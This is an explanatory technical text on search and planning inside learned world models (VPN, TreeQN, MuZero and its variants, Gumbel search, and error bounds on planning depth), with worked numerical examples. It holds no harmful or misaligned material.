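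Later work gives better reasons for averaging, though not for equal weights. Farquhar and colleagues mix in the values of intermediate states in TreeQN to reduce the influence of outliers and encourage those states to be meaningful. *Q-Learning With World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between two kinds of error. A direct estimate from the Q-network is unaffected by errors in the model but is only as good as the network. An estimate backed up from imagined steps uses more information but accumulates model error with depth. The paper's agent, QWM, gives the two estimates equal weight at every level. It controls a simulated robot arm and searches in a model that predicts the arm's actual state or a video of it, not an abstract state.

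The rules weight value estimates very differently. The table shows the share of weight each rule gives, in a depth-three search, to estimates made after zero, one, two or three imagined steps, before discounting. TreeQN's weight $\lambda$ is adjustable, and the table uses 0.8 for illustration.

| Backup rule | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
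| VPN | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| TreeQN, $\lambda = 0.8$ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| QWM | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

All three averages have a drawback when the model is accurate. In a VPN search of depth five, a reward predicted at the fifth step appears in only one of the five returns, so it counts for a fifth of its discounted size. The other four returns reflect it only if the value estimates of earlier states already account for it. Averaging therefore keeps part of the value error that the search is meant to correct.

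### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two options, the discount is 0.9, and the model predicts the following:

| Option | Reward $r$ | Value of next state $V(s')$ | Best one-step Q-value at next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

At depth one, A is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ and B is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 2.5 = 2.25$, so the agent takes A. At depth two, VPN averages the last two columns with equal weights:

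$$Q^2(A) = 1 + 0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9\right) = 2.305$$

$$Q^2(B) = 0 + 0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4.9\right) = 3.33$$

The agent now takes B. A search that kept only the option that initially looked best at the root would have discarded B.

A plain maximum would use only the deepest estimate, not the column of state values. A would then be worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.81$ and B would be worth $0.9 \times 4.9 = 4.41$. If the prediction of 4.9 is correct, 4.41 is the right value for B, and the averaged backup underestimates it by more than 1. B has the higher value under both backups.

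If 4.9 is a prediction error and the true figure is 1.5, B is worth only 1.35, less than either estimate of A. The error of 3.4 raises the estimate of B by 3.06 under the plain maximum and by 1.53 under the averaged backup. Averaging halves the error's effect, but the agent still takes B because its averaged estimate of 3.33 is well above A's 2.305.

Averaging protects the agent only against smaller errors. The plain maximum prefers B when the model's prediction exceeds 2.01, while the averaged backup prefers B only when the prediction exceeds 2.62. If the model had predicted 2.4 instead of 4.9, the plain maximum would have chosen B (2.16 to 1.81), but the averaged backup would have chosen A (2.305 to 2.205).

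### The cost of a search

A full search that tries four options at every state to depth five predicts $4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1{,}024 = 1{,}364$ states. VPN tries four options per state down to depth three and one per state after that, which reduces the total to $4 + 16 + 64 + 64 + 64 = 212$.

The real saving is smaller. To rank the options at a state, VPN has to apply its model to all of them, including those it then discards. The states it expands number 1, 4, 16, 64 and 64 over the five levels, or 149 in total, and with four options each this makes 596 applications of the model. The schedule therefore cuts the work by a factor of 2.3, not the 6.4 that the number of kept states suggests. With Atari's 18 actions the difference is far larger:

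| Search to depth five | 4 options | 18 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree, imagined states | 1,364 | 2,000,718 |
| VPN's schedule, states kept | 212 | 212 |
| VPN's schedule, applications of the model | 596 | 2,682 |

The number of actions now multiplies the computation only once, in the ranking step, instead of at every level. In its Atari experiments, VPN searched only to depth three, which takes at most 378 applications of the model, compared with 6,174 for a full tree.

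VPN keeps $b$ options per state, so its tree still grows exponentially with depth when $b$ is above one. Limiting the number of states at each level prevents this. *SoftTreeMax* (2022) trained agents with search depths from one to eight, using a GPU-based Atari emulator instead of a learned model. From depth three on, it capped each level at 1,024 states by dropping the least promising paths.

Dong and colleagues' QWM also keeps a fixed number of paths at each level, but it ranks them with less computation. Its Q-network scores an action directly from the state, so QWM can decide whether to pursue an action before running the world model on it. VPN has to predict the next state to compute each Q-value. Running the model less often is important for QWM because its model for camera images is adapted from a video generator with five billion parameters. QWM ranks each path by the sum of the discounted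 Q-values along it. This sum is not an estimate of the return, since each Q-value already includes all future rewards, but it favours paths with high Q-values at every step.

### Making each step longer

An agent can also look further ahead without a larger tree if each imagined step covers more time. In Collect, where the agent moves through a maze to gather goals before time runs out, an option moves it in one direction to the next junction or the end of the corridor. If such a move takes three time steps on average, five options cover 15 time steps. Searching all four directions at each of 15 single steps would mean comparing $4^{15}$ sequences, about a billion. Planning with options makes the plans little worse, because the agent rarely has a reason to stop halfway along a corridor.

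Atari games have no obvious equivalent of a corridor, so Oh and colleagues repeated each action for 10 frames (a frame-skip of 10) instead of the usual 4. Three imagined steps then cover 30 frames, or half a second of play. With a frame-skip of 4, the same half second would take eight steps, and the number of full action sequences would rise from 5,832 to about 11 billion. Farquhar and colleagues used the same frame-skip of 10 in TreeQN for this reason. However, the agent can then change its action only six times a second, and Oh and colleagues note that this coarser control may make some games harder to learn.

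*OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent learn when to take longer steps. It adds a network to MuZero that proposes at most one option for each state, the longest sequence of actions whose combined probability under the policy stays above one half. If the policy gives each of the next four actions a probability of 0.8, the option contains the first three, because $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. In a single application, the dynamics network predicts the state at the end of the option and the total discounted reward along the way. Since each state gains at most one extra branch, the search tree becomes deeper without becoming much wider.

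MuZero's search extends its tree a fixed number of times, 50 in these experiments, instead of stopping at a fixed depth. Over 26 Atari games, the average depth of the tree, counted in single actions, was 14.5 without options, 20.7 with options of up to three actions, and 24.9 with options of up to six. About three quarters of the options that the agent used repeated one action, so the agent had largely learned a frame-skip that varies with the situation, on top of the usual frame-skip of 4. More than 60 per cent of its decisions were still single actions.

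The deepest trees did not produce the best scores. The mean human-normalised score was 923 per cent without options, 1,054 per cent with shorter options and 1,026 per cent with longer ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that in games with many useful combinations of actions, such as *Bank Heist*, the dynamics network has too many different multi-step transitions to learn. Longer steps thus shift some of the difficulty from searching to learning the model.

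### Searching the full tree inside the network

TreeQN's full tree discards nothing. It passes the predictions back up with

$$Q(z,a) = r(z,a) + \gamma V^{\lambda}(z^a), \qquad V^{\lambda}(z) = (1-\lambda)\,V(z) + \lambda\, B\big(Q(z,\cdot)\big)$$

where $z^a$ is the abstract state that follows $z$ after action $a$. At the last level, $V^\lambda(z)$ is simply $V(z)$. The weight $\lambda$ is the same at every level, whereas VPN's weights change with the remaining depth. The function $B$ takes the place of the maximum:

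$$B(x) = \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The weights $p_i$ come from a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger weights. For two actions with Q-values of 3 and 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so $B$ is 2.76, whereas a maximum would give 3.

Unlike a maximum, which responds only to its largest input, the softmax lets the training gradient reach every branch. The effect of a small change in one input is

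$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x_i} = p_i\,(1 + x_i - B)$$

In the example this is 1.09 for the better action and −0.09 for the worse one. The second is negative because raising the worse action's value shifts weight onto it and away from the better one. Because both branches receive a training signal, TreeQN, unlike VPN, also trains its model on action sequences that the agent did not take.

The softmax gives nearly equal weight to Q-values that are close together. With values of 0.3 and 0.1, the shares are 0.55 and 0.45, and $B$ is 0.21, barely above the plain average of 0.2. The search then evaluates later steps as though the agent would choose its actions almost at random. A temperature parameter that sharpens the shares would correct this. Farquhar and colleagues considered learning one but found no difference in practice and left the temperature at 1.

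*SoftTreeMax* (2023), a later version of the emulator-based work, gives a separate reason for using every branch. Its agent learns by policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities directly but has very noisy updates. The policy is a differentiable tree whose gradient combines all the leaves instead of relying on one sampled action. Gradient variance, a measure of this noise, fell by three orders of magnitude in the Atari experiments. Because the emulator is exact, this does not show that gradients through a learned model's less likely branches are equally useful.

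A full tree also avoids sudden jumps in the loss during training. Mittal and Lee (2024) proved in *Differentiable Tree Search Network* that if a network always expands every action to a fixed depth, its Q-values change continuously as its weights change. This guarantee fails when the search selects which branches to expand. Suppose that A and B from the worked example are options at an imagined state and that the search keeps only one of them. It keeps A and backs up a value of 2.305. If training gradually raises B's one-step Q-value above A's, the search switches to B and the backed-up value jumps by more than 1. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps. VPN avoids the problem because it never sends gradients through its search tree.

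TreeQN's tree grows exponentially with depth, which VPN's pruning was designed to avoid. With 18 actions, a tree of depth two contains 342 imagined states. Each training update covers 80 real steps, so it sends gradients through as many as 27,360 imagined states. Farquhar and colleagues used trees no deeper than three levels in a box-pushing puzzle with four moves, and two in Atari.

Mittal and Lee also train through the tree but don't fix its depth. Their network, D-TSN, expands one state at a time. It scores each unexpanded state by the predicted rewards on the way to it plus its estimated value, then samples the next one to expand from a softmax over these scores. Because the choice is random, a small change in the weights changes the probability of each tree only slightly, so the expected loss over trees, which training minimises, is continuous. To train the choice of which state to expand,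 the method credits each expansion with the change in the loss from that point on.

With 18 actions, a depth-two TreeQN uses 19 expansions to produce 342 imagined states. D-TSN could use the same 19 expansions to follow a single sequence of actions to depth 19, or spread them over several promising sequences. Trained on limited recorded data, D-TSN outperformed TreeQN on a grid navigation task and on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels.

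## Monte Carlo tree search inside the learned model

Like D-TSN, MuZero expands one imagined state at a time. It limits its search to 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, rather than presetting a depth or branching factor. Each simulation adds one state to the tree, and the results of earlier simulations determine where. The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS methods originally estimated the value of a new state by simulating play from it several times and averaging the outcomes, but MuZero uses its value prediction.

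### One simulation

Every node of the tree is an abstract state. For each action $a$ at a state $s$, the program stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, a mean value $Q(s,a)$, the policy prior $P(s,a)$, the predicted reward and the next state. The encoder computes the root state from the real observations. Each simulation then has three stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the action with the highest score, until it reaches an action that it has not yet tried from that state. It looks up the states and rewards along the way, so no network runs.
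2. **Expansion.** The dynamics function predicts the reward and the next state for the untried action. The prediction function gives the new state a value and a prior.
3. **Backup.** The program updates $N$ and $Q$ for every action on the path.

The score in the selection stage is known as pUCT:

$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}, \qquad C(s) = c_1 + \log\left(1 + \frac{N(s) + 1}{c_2}\right)$$

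Here $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to all the actions at $s$. The second term is a bonus for actions to which the network assigns high probability but which the search has rarely tried. It shrinks with each visit to the action and grows slowly as the search visits other actions. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$. Because $c_2$ is so large, the logarithm has little effect at normal search budgets, adding 0.003 to $c_1$ after 50 visits and 0.04 after 800. Doubling $C(s)$ would take about 49,000 visits.

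If a simulation follows the actions $a^1, \dots, a^l$ and reaches a new state with value $v^l$, the backup computes a discounted return for each action $a^k$ on the path and adds it to that action's running average:

$$G^k = r^k + \gamma r^{k+1} + \dots + \gamma^{l-k} r^l + \gamma^{l-k+1} v^l, \qquad Q \leftarrow \frac{N Q + G^k}{N+1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N+1$$

Huang and colleagues write the return this way, while the formula in the MuZero paper starts one reward later, apparently because of an indexing error. VPN backs up the maximum over the options it tried, but MuZero averages over simulations. As the search visits the better actions more often, the average moves towards the maximum.

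The score adds a value to a bonus based on probabilities, which makes sense only if the two have similar sizes. To avoid a separate setting for each Atari game, Schrittwieser and colleagues rescale every $Q$ with the smallest and largest values found in the tree so far:

$$\overline{Q}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

Each MuZero simulation runs the dynamics function at most once, so an Atari decision takes about 50 applications of the model, while VPN's search to depth three takes up to 378 with 18 actions. MuZero's tree can still be much deeper. In Huang and colleagues' MuZero baseline, the deepest tree in each game averaged 48.5 steps, so nearly all 50 simulations in those trees extended a single line of play.

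### Five simulations by hand

Suppose the root has two actions, A with a prior of 0.6 and B with a prior of 0.4, and the discount is 0.9. Action B brings a reward of 0.5, and no other action in the example brings a reward. At every deeper state, one action has a prior of 0.7. All values lie between 0 and 1, so the example leaves out the rescaling. Before the first simulation, there are no visits and both scores are zero. The example breaks such ties in favour of the action with the higher prior.

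| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Path | Value of new state | Return at root | Visits to A, B | $Q(A)$ | $Q(B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.5 | 0.450 | 1, 0 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.825 | 0.500 | A, one step further | 0.2 | 0.162 | 2, 0 | 0.306 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.707 | B | 0.4 | 0.860 | 2, 1 | 0.306 | 0.860 |
| 4 | 0.739 | 1.293 | B, one step further | 0.5 | 0.905 | 2, 2 | 0.306 | 0.883 |
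| 5 | 0.806 | 1.216 | B, two steps further | 0.6 | 0.937 | 2, 3 | 0.306 | 0.901 |

The first two simulations go to A because of its prior. The second reaches a poor state behind A, which lowers A's average, while B's bonus has grown because B has no visits. The third simulation therefore tries B and finds the reward, and from then on the values outweigh the prior. A's bonus keeps growing, however, and if B's average stayed at 0.90, the eleventh simulation would return to A.

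After five simulations, the visit shares are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. These shares are the training target for the policy. The network gave A the larger prior in this search, but after training it would give B the larger prior in a search from a similar state.

The visit counts also determine the action MuZero takes in the real environment. When generating training data in Atari, it draws an action with probability proportional to $N(a)^{1/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls from 1 to 0.5 and then 0.25 during training. In the example, B's probability would be 0.60, 0.69 and 0.84 at these three settings. The agent explores widely at first and later mostly takes the action with the most visits.

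### What the model replaces

The search comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero had the rules of each game, and its search used them for three things that MuZero leaves to its networks:

- **Transitions.** AlphaZero's simulator computed the exact position after each move. MuZero uses the state that its dynamics function predicts.
- **Legal moves.** AlphaZero removed illegal moves from the prior everywhere in the tree. MuZero does so only at the root, where it can ask the real environment. Illegal moves never occur in the training games, so the network soon learns to give them almost no probability deeper in the tree.
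- **The end of the game.** AlphaZero stopped at a final position and used the true result. MuZero's search can continue past the end, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the same value there.

MuZero's simulated lines of play can include moves that the real game forbids, and only the network's predictions steer the search away from them. MuZero also handles discounting and rewards during play, which AlphaZero's board games did not need. Like AlphaZero, it assumes that each action leads to exactly one next state. Later agents drop this assumption by adding chance nodes to the tree.

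### What the visit counts approximate

The pUCT formula is a hand-made rule, and its makers did not derive it from an objective. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit counts nevertheless approximate the solution to a well-defined problem. At a state with prior $\pi_\theta$ and search values $q$, the problem is to find the policy

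$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y} \Big[ \sum_a q(a)\, y(a) - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, y) \Big], \qquad \lambda_N = c\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{|\mathcal{A}| + N}$$

The sum is the expected value of a candidate policy $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $y$ is from the prior. $N$ is the number of visits to the state, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $c$ is the constant in pUCT. The penalty weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a longer search relies more on its own values and less on the prior. Model-free policy optimisation methods solve similar problems but take $q$ from sampled experience or a network instead of a tree.

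The solution has the form $\bar\pi(a) = \lambda_N \pi_\theta(a) / (\alpha - q(a))$, where $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. After the five simulations above, $\lambda_N$ is 0.40 and $\bar\pi$ is 0.29 for A and 0.71 for B, compared with visit shares of 0.4 and 0.6. Grill and colleagues proved that pUCT always selects an action whose visit share, with one extra visit counted per action, is no larger than its probability under $\bar\pi$. Here the sixth simulation would go to B, which brings the visit shares closer to $\bar\pi$. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes $\bar\pi$ as the policy that makes the scores of all actions equal. In the example, both actions score 1.13 if $\bar\pi$ replaces the visit shares in the score.

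The approximation is poor with few simulations. With five, every visit share is a multiple of 0.2, an unvisited action gets zero, and a good state found late in the search barely changes the counts. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with $\bar\pi$ in a scaled-down MuZero, both for choosing real actions and as the training target, and also drew actions from $\bar\pi$ inside the tree. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, this agent performed far better than MuZero with 5 simulations, and the two were comparable from about 24 simulations onwards. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using $\bar\pi$ as the training target. With 50, most of it came from drawing actions from $\bar\pi$ inside the tree, probably because the deeper states still have few visits even when the root has many.

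### Controlling breadth

The score contains no branching factor, but the prior similarly limits how many actions the search tries. An untried action has $Q = 0$, so its score is about $1.25\,P\sqrt{N}$, or $8.75\,P$ at the last of 50 simulations. If some other action always scores at least 0.8, the search never visits an action with a prior below 0.09. MuZero mixes random noise into the root's prior so that the search occasionally tries unlikely actions.

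This still requires a prior for every action. Go has 362 moves, including passing, and a robot joint can take any angle within its range. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, therefore let the search consider only a random sample of actions at each state. Their agent, Sampled MuZero, draws $K$ actions from a proposal distribution $\beta$ and uses a corrected prior in pUCT:

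$$\hat\pi_\beta(a) \propto \frac{\hat\beta(a)}{\beta(a)}\, \pi(a)$$

Here $\hat\beta(a)$ is the share of the $K$ draws that produced action $a$. The proposal is normally the policy network itself, so the formula reduces to $\hat\beta$. If four draws give $a$, $a$, $b$ and $c$, the search uses priors of 0.5 for $a$ and 0.25 each for $b$ and $c$, whatever probabilities the network gave these actions. A likely action is already more likely to be drawn, so using its probability again in the score would count the prior twice. Hubert and colleagues proved that the resulting visit shares converge to those of a search over all actions as $K$ grows. In their tests, the corrected prior was much more robust than the original one.

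In Go, Sampled MuZero with 50 sampled moves per state nearly matched a search over all 362. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, two sampled actions were too few for efficient learning, but three came close to the full search. These results come from a single training run per setting. Sampled MuZero also learned to control a simulated humanoid with 56 action dimensions, and it outperformed earlier published results on the humanoid tasks with less than a tenth of the interaction.

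### Improving the policy with very few simulations

Search is useful for training only if it produces a better policy than the prior it started from. With few simulations, AlphaZero's rules do not guarantee this. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) gives a counterexample. Three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Following the network earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable actions and then takes one of them earns 0. Without noise, pUCT makes the same choices here. Training on the resulting visit shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 pushes the network's probability for the best action toward 0.

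Gumbel MuZero, the agent that Danihelka and colleagues propose, chooses the actions to try at random, but without trying any of them twice:

1. It adds an independent random number $g(a)$, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each action's probability.
2. It searches the $n$ actions with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing $n$ different actions from the policy, one after another.
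3. It takes the action with the highest $g(a) + \log \pi(a) + \sigma(q(a))$ among them, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function.

On average, this procedure does at least as well as the policy if the search evaluates actions correctly, which is not always true with a learned model. Without the $\sigma(q)$ term, picking the action with the highest sum in step 3 would be the same as sampling from the policy. Adding the term can change the choice only to an action with an equal or higher value.

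In the counterexample, two draws include the third action with probability 0.49. If $\sigma$ weights the values heavily enough, the agent takes that action whenever it is drawn and earns 0.49 on average instead of 0.2.

With larger simulation budgets, the agent uses Sequential Halving to allocate simulations among the sampled actions. In each round, it divides that round's simulations equally among the remaining actions, then drops the worse half. With 200 simulations and 16 actions, there are four rounds of about 50 simulations each. The agent does not use pUCT at the root because pUCT suits problems where the result of every trial counts. At the root, only the final choice matters, so simulating an action that turns out to be bad does no harm.

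The training target changes as well. Danihelka and colleagues fill in the value of each untried action with an estimate of the policy's average value, and then shift the prior towards the better actions:

$$\pi' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log \pi + \sigma(q_{\text{completed}})\big), \qquad \sigma(q) = \big(50 + \max_b N(b)\big)\, c_{\text{scale}}\, q$$

Suppose the two draws miss the third action. With $c_{\text{scale}} = 0.1$, the setting for Atari, and an exact average value of 0.2, the target becomes 0.37, 0.22 and 0.41. The third action's probability doubles even though the search never visited it, because the two tried actions had lower values than the policy's average.

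On a 9 by 9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer training simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero learned with 2. On Atari, Gumbel MuZero did not use Sequential Halving with 18 or fewer simulations, so its gain there came from the sampling and the new target. With 400 simulations on a full-size Go board, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero.

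However, giving the search's value estimates too much weight can hurt performance. In the Atari game *Beam Rider*, where the screen does not show everything that matters, a large $c_{\text{scale}}$ made the agent worse because the values outweighed the prior.

Recent work often builds on these methods. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) samples candidate actions as Sampled MuZero does and then runs a Gumbel search over them. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) uses board games to compare rules for shifting the prior towards better actions inside the same Gumbel search.

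### Deeper and faster trees

A simulation normally adds one action to a line of play, but in OptionZero, Huang and colleagues' extension of MuZero with learned options, it can add several. At each state, the search first chooses a single action with pUCT. If the state's proposed option begins with that action, the search then chooses between the single action and the whole option. With options of up to three actions, 50 simulations can reach a depth of 150.

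However, OptionZero's gain over MuZero does not always come from a deeper tree. In the Atari game *Hero*, the average tree depth fell from 22.3 to 12.2 when options of up to six actions became available, while the score rose from 13,568 to 19,919.

MCTS is also hard to speed up with parallel hardware, because each simulation needs the visit counts from the previous one. *TransZero* (Malmsten and Böhmer, 2025) removes this dependence partly by using a transformer, a network that processes a whole sequence at once, as its dynamics function. The transformer takes the root state and all the actions in a subtree and predicts all the resulting states in one pass. A mask ensures that each predicted state depends only on the root and the actions that lead to it.

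TransZero also replaces visit counts with an estimate of each value's variance. An average over many states has a low variance, so the inverse of the variance can do the job of the count, both in pUCT and in the policy target. The value of a state is then an average over its actions, with weights proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}[Q(a)]}\; e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours the actions with the highest values.

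| Task | MuZero's simulations | TransZero's simulations | States added per simulation | MuZero's reward | TransZero's reward | Speed-up in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LunarLander* | 50 | 2 | 84 | 220 | 220 | 11 times |
| *MiniGrid* | 25 | 4 | 12 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 2.5 times |

Both tasks are simple and have at most four actions. TransZero adds complete subtrees, so the number of states grows exponentially with depth, which pUCT avoids. Adding three levels creates 84 states with four actions, but 6,174 with Atari's 18. Malmsten and Böhmer estimate that the theoretical speed-up on one graphics card peaks at 560 times for about 1,640 simulations and falls to 270 times for about 6,170.

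*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) keeps the selective tree and runs several simulations through it at once. Because pUCT is deterministic, parallel simulations using it would all follow the same path. Established methods prevent this by temporarily counting visits that are still in progress, but then the simulations have to wait for one another, and the visit shares no longer approximate an improved policy. Oren and colleagues instead sample each path from the improved policy that Gumbel MuZero uses. They merge duplicate paths, because evaluating the same state twice with the same network adds no information.

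With equal numbers of simulations, this method matched or beat established methods in chess, Go, simulated robot control and several puzzles. Its proofs assume an exact, deterministic model. In a training test with AlphaZero, four parallel paths per simulation led to faster learning per frame of play than a sequential Gumbel search. When the agent with four paths produced only a quarter as many training targets, it did about as well as the sequential one. The extra computation could therefore have been used equally well to search more positions during training. Parallel search has a clear advantage when an agent has to choose a move quickly, because the agent can't use the extra computation to search other positions instead.

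## Why more depth or breadth can make decisions worse

An agent with more computation can search deeper or try more actions at each imagined state. Either change can lower its score, even when the model is exact. A search takes the action with the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is often the one with the largest error.

### Depth with a perfect model

Suppose that a model predicts every reward and every next state correctly, and that the value estimate $V(s)$ is never more than $e$ away from the true optimal value. The agent searches to depth $h$, takes the first action of the best sequence, and searches again from the next state. Three steps give a limit on how much return it can lose compared with optimal play:

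1. The score of each action sequence consists of exact rewards plus a value estimate multiplied by $\gamma^h$. The score is therefore off by at most $\gamma^h e$.
2. At worst, the best action scores $\gamma^h e$ too low and another action scores $\gamma^h e$ too high. The action that the agent takes is then worth up to $2\gamma^h e$ less than the best one.
3. The agent can make a mistake of this size at every step. The discounted sum of these mistakes is at most

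$$2\gamma^h e\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma^h e}{1-\gamma}$$

Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP*, state a slightly more general version, in which the agent also simulates a fixed policy for some steps before it uses the value estimate. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 1$, the limits are:

| Planning depth | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
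| Largest possible loss | 18 | 11.8 | 7.0 | 2.4 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best possible return is 10, so the first two figures are too large to rule anything out. The trend in the table is more useful. With a perfect model and a fixed value error, each extra step lowers the limit by 10 per cent.

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) derives a bound with $1-\gamma^h$ in the denominator, which gives 2.9 at depth five instead of 11.8. The proof assumes that the agent carries out all $h$ actions before it searches again, so it can make a mistake only once every $h$ steps. The bound therefore does not cover agents such as VPN, which search before every action.

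### Errors in the model

In a learned model, the predicted rewards are wrong too. Let the reward at imagined step $j$ be off by at most $\delta_j$, in an environment without randomness. The score of a sequence is then off by at most

$$E(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \gamma^{j-1}\delta_j + \gamma^h e$$

and the loss is at most $2E(h)/(1-\gamma)$. Searching one step deeper replaces part of the value estimate with one more predicted reward, which changes the error by

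$$E(h+1) - E(h) = \gamma^h\left[\,\delta_{h+1} - (1-\gamma)\,e\,\right]$$

In the worst case, then, another step helps only if the next reward prediction is off by less than $(1-\gamma)$ times the value error. Take $\gamma = 0.97$, a value error of 1, and reward errors of 0.01 at the first step, 0.02 at the second, and so on:

| Depth | Error from rewards | Error from final value | Total $E(h)$ | Largest possible loss |
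|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 65.3 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.941 | 0.970 | 64.7 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.913 | 0.970 | 64.7 |
| 5 | 0.138 | 0.859 | 0.997 | 66.5 |
| 10 | 0.459 | 0.737 | 1.197 | 79.8 |

Depths two and three tie because the third reward error, 0.03, is exactly $(1-0.97) \times 1$. Both are only 1 per cent better than depth one, while depth ten is 22 per cent worse than depth one. The best depth depends on the discount as well as on the model. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the threshold rises to 0.1, and the best depth for the same reward errors is nine or ten. A discount close to 1 gives distant rewards more weight, but each extra step then removes very little of the value error.

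It is reasonable to assume that reward errors grow in proportion to the step number. Sikchi and colleagues measure the model's error by the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to any event after one step. If this difference is at most $\epsilon$, the probabilities can differ by up to $t\epsilon$ after $t$ steps. Their bound also includes a source of error that the table leaves out, because a search with a wrong model ends in the wrong state and uses that state's value.

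In 2026, *HaM-World* kept the trained weights fixed on four simulated control tasks and varied only the planning horizon, which was normally 6 steps. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as at 6 steps, but the return on three of the tasks was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower. Model error may explain only part of this drop, because the planner samples a fixed number of action sequences, which have to cover many more possibilities at longer horizons.

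An agent seldom knows the size of its own errors, so it can't calculate the best depth directly. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how much error the model accumulates around each state and shortens the horizon where the error is large. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, combine all depths instead of choosing one:

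$$Q^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lambda^i Q_i + \lambda^H Q_H$$

Here $Q_i$ is the estimate from $i$ imagined steps followed by the learned Q-value. The weighting is geometric, as in TreeQN, with an extra term for the estimate that uses no imagined steps. Since $\lambda$ can take any value between 0 and 1, it can be adjusted more finely than a whole number of steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues lower it during training, so that the agent relies on the model at first and on the learned Q-values later. In simulated robot tasks with a deliberately wrong model (a cart and pole with the wrong masses, for example), their agent performed about as well as a planner that had the true dynamics.

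### What the worst-case bound leaves out

The calculation above uses the same value error $e$ at every depth. In practice, value estimates are often more accurate deeper in the tree. In Pong, it is hard to predict who will win a point while the ball is in the middle of the screen, but easy once the ball has passed the paddle. If $e_h$ is the value error at depth $h$, another step helps when

$$\delta_{h+1} < e_h - \gamma\, e_{h+1}$$

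Suppose the value error is 1 at depth one and falls by 10 per cent with each further step. With $\gamma = 0.97$ and the same reward errors as before, the best depth is seven instead of two or three. If deeper states are easier to evaluate, a search can therefore benefit from several more steps than the simple bound implies.

Under the same formula, if the value error grows by more than about 3 per cent per step, each extra step makes the bound worse, even when every predicted reward is exact. This can happen when a search reaches states that the agent rarely visited in training.

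The bound is also pessimistic in other ways:

- **Shared errors cancel.** If every value estimate is too high by 10, then $e = 10$, but a fixed-depth search still chooses the same actions, because every sequence gains the same amount.
- **Small errors may not change any decision.** Suppose the best action is always worth at least 0.5 more than any other, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $e = 1$ and a perfect model. At depth 14, the scores can mislead the agent by at most 0.46, so it always chooses correctly and loses nothing. The bound still allows a loss of 4.6. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general result: in a finite problem, a long enough exact lookahead is optimal however wrong the value estimates are.
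- **Errors matter only where they can affect the agent.** *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) covers tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest cost. Its bound weights each poor decision by how often the agent visits that state, and it counts value errors only in states one step away from those visits.

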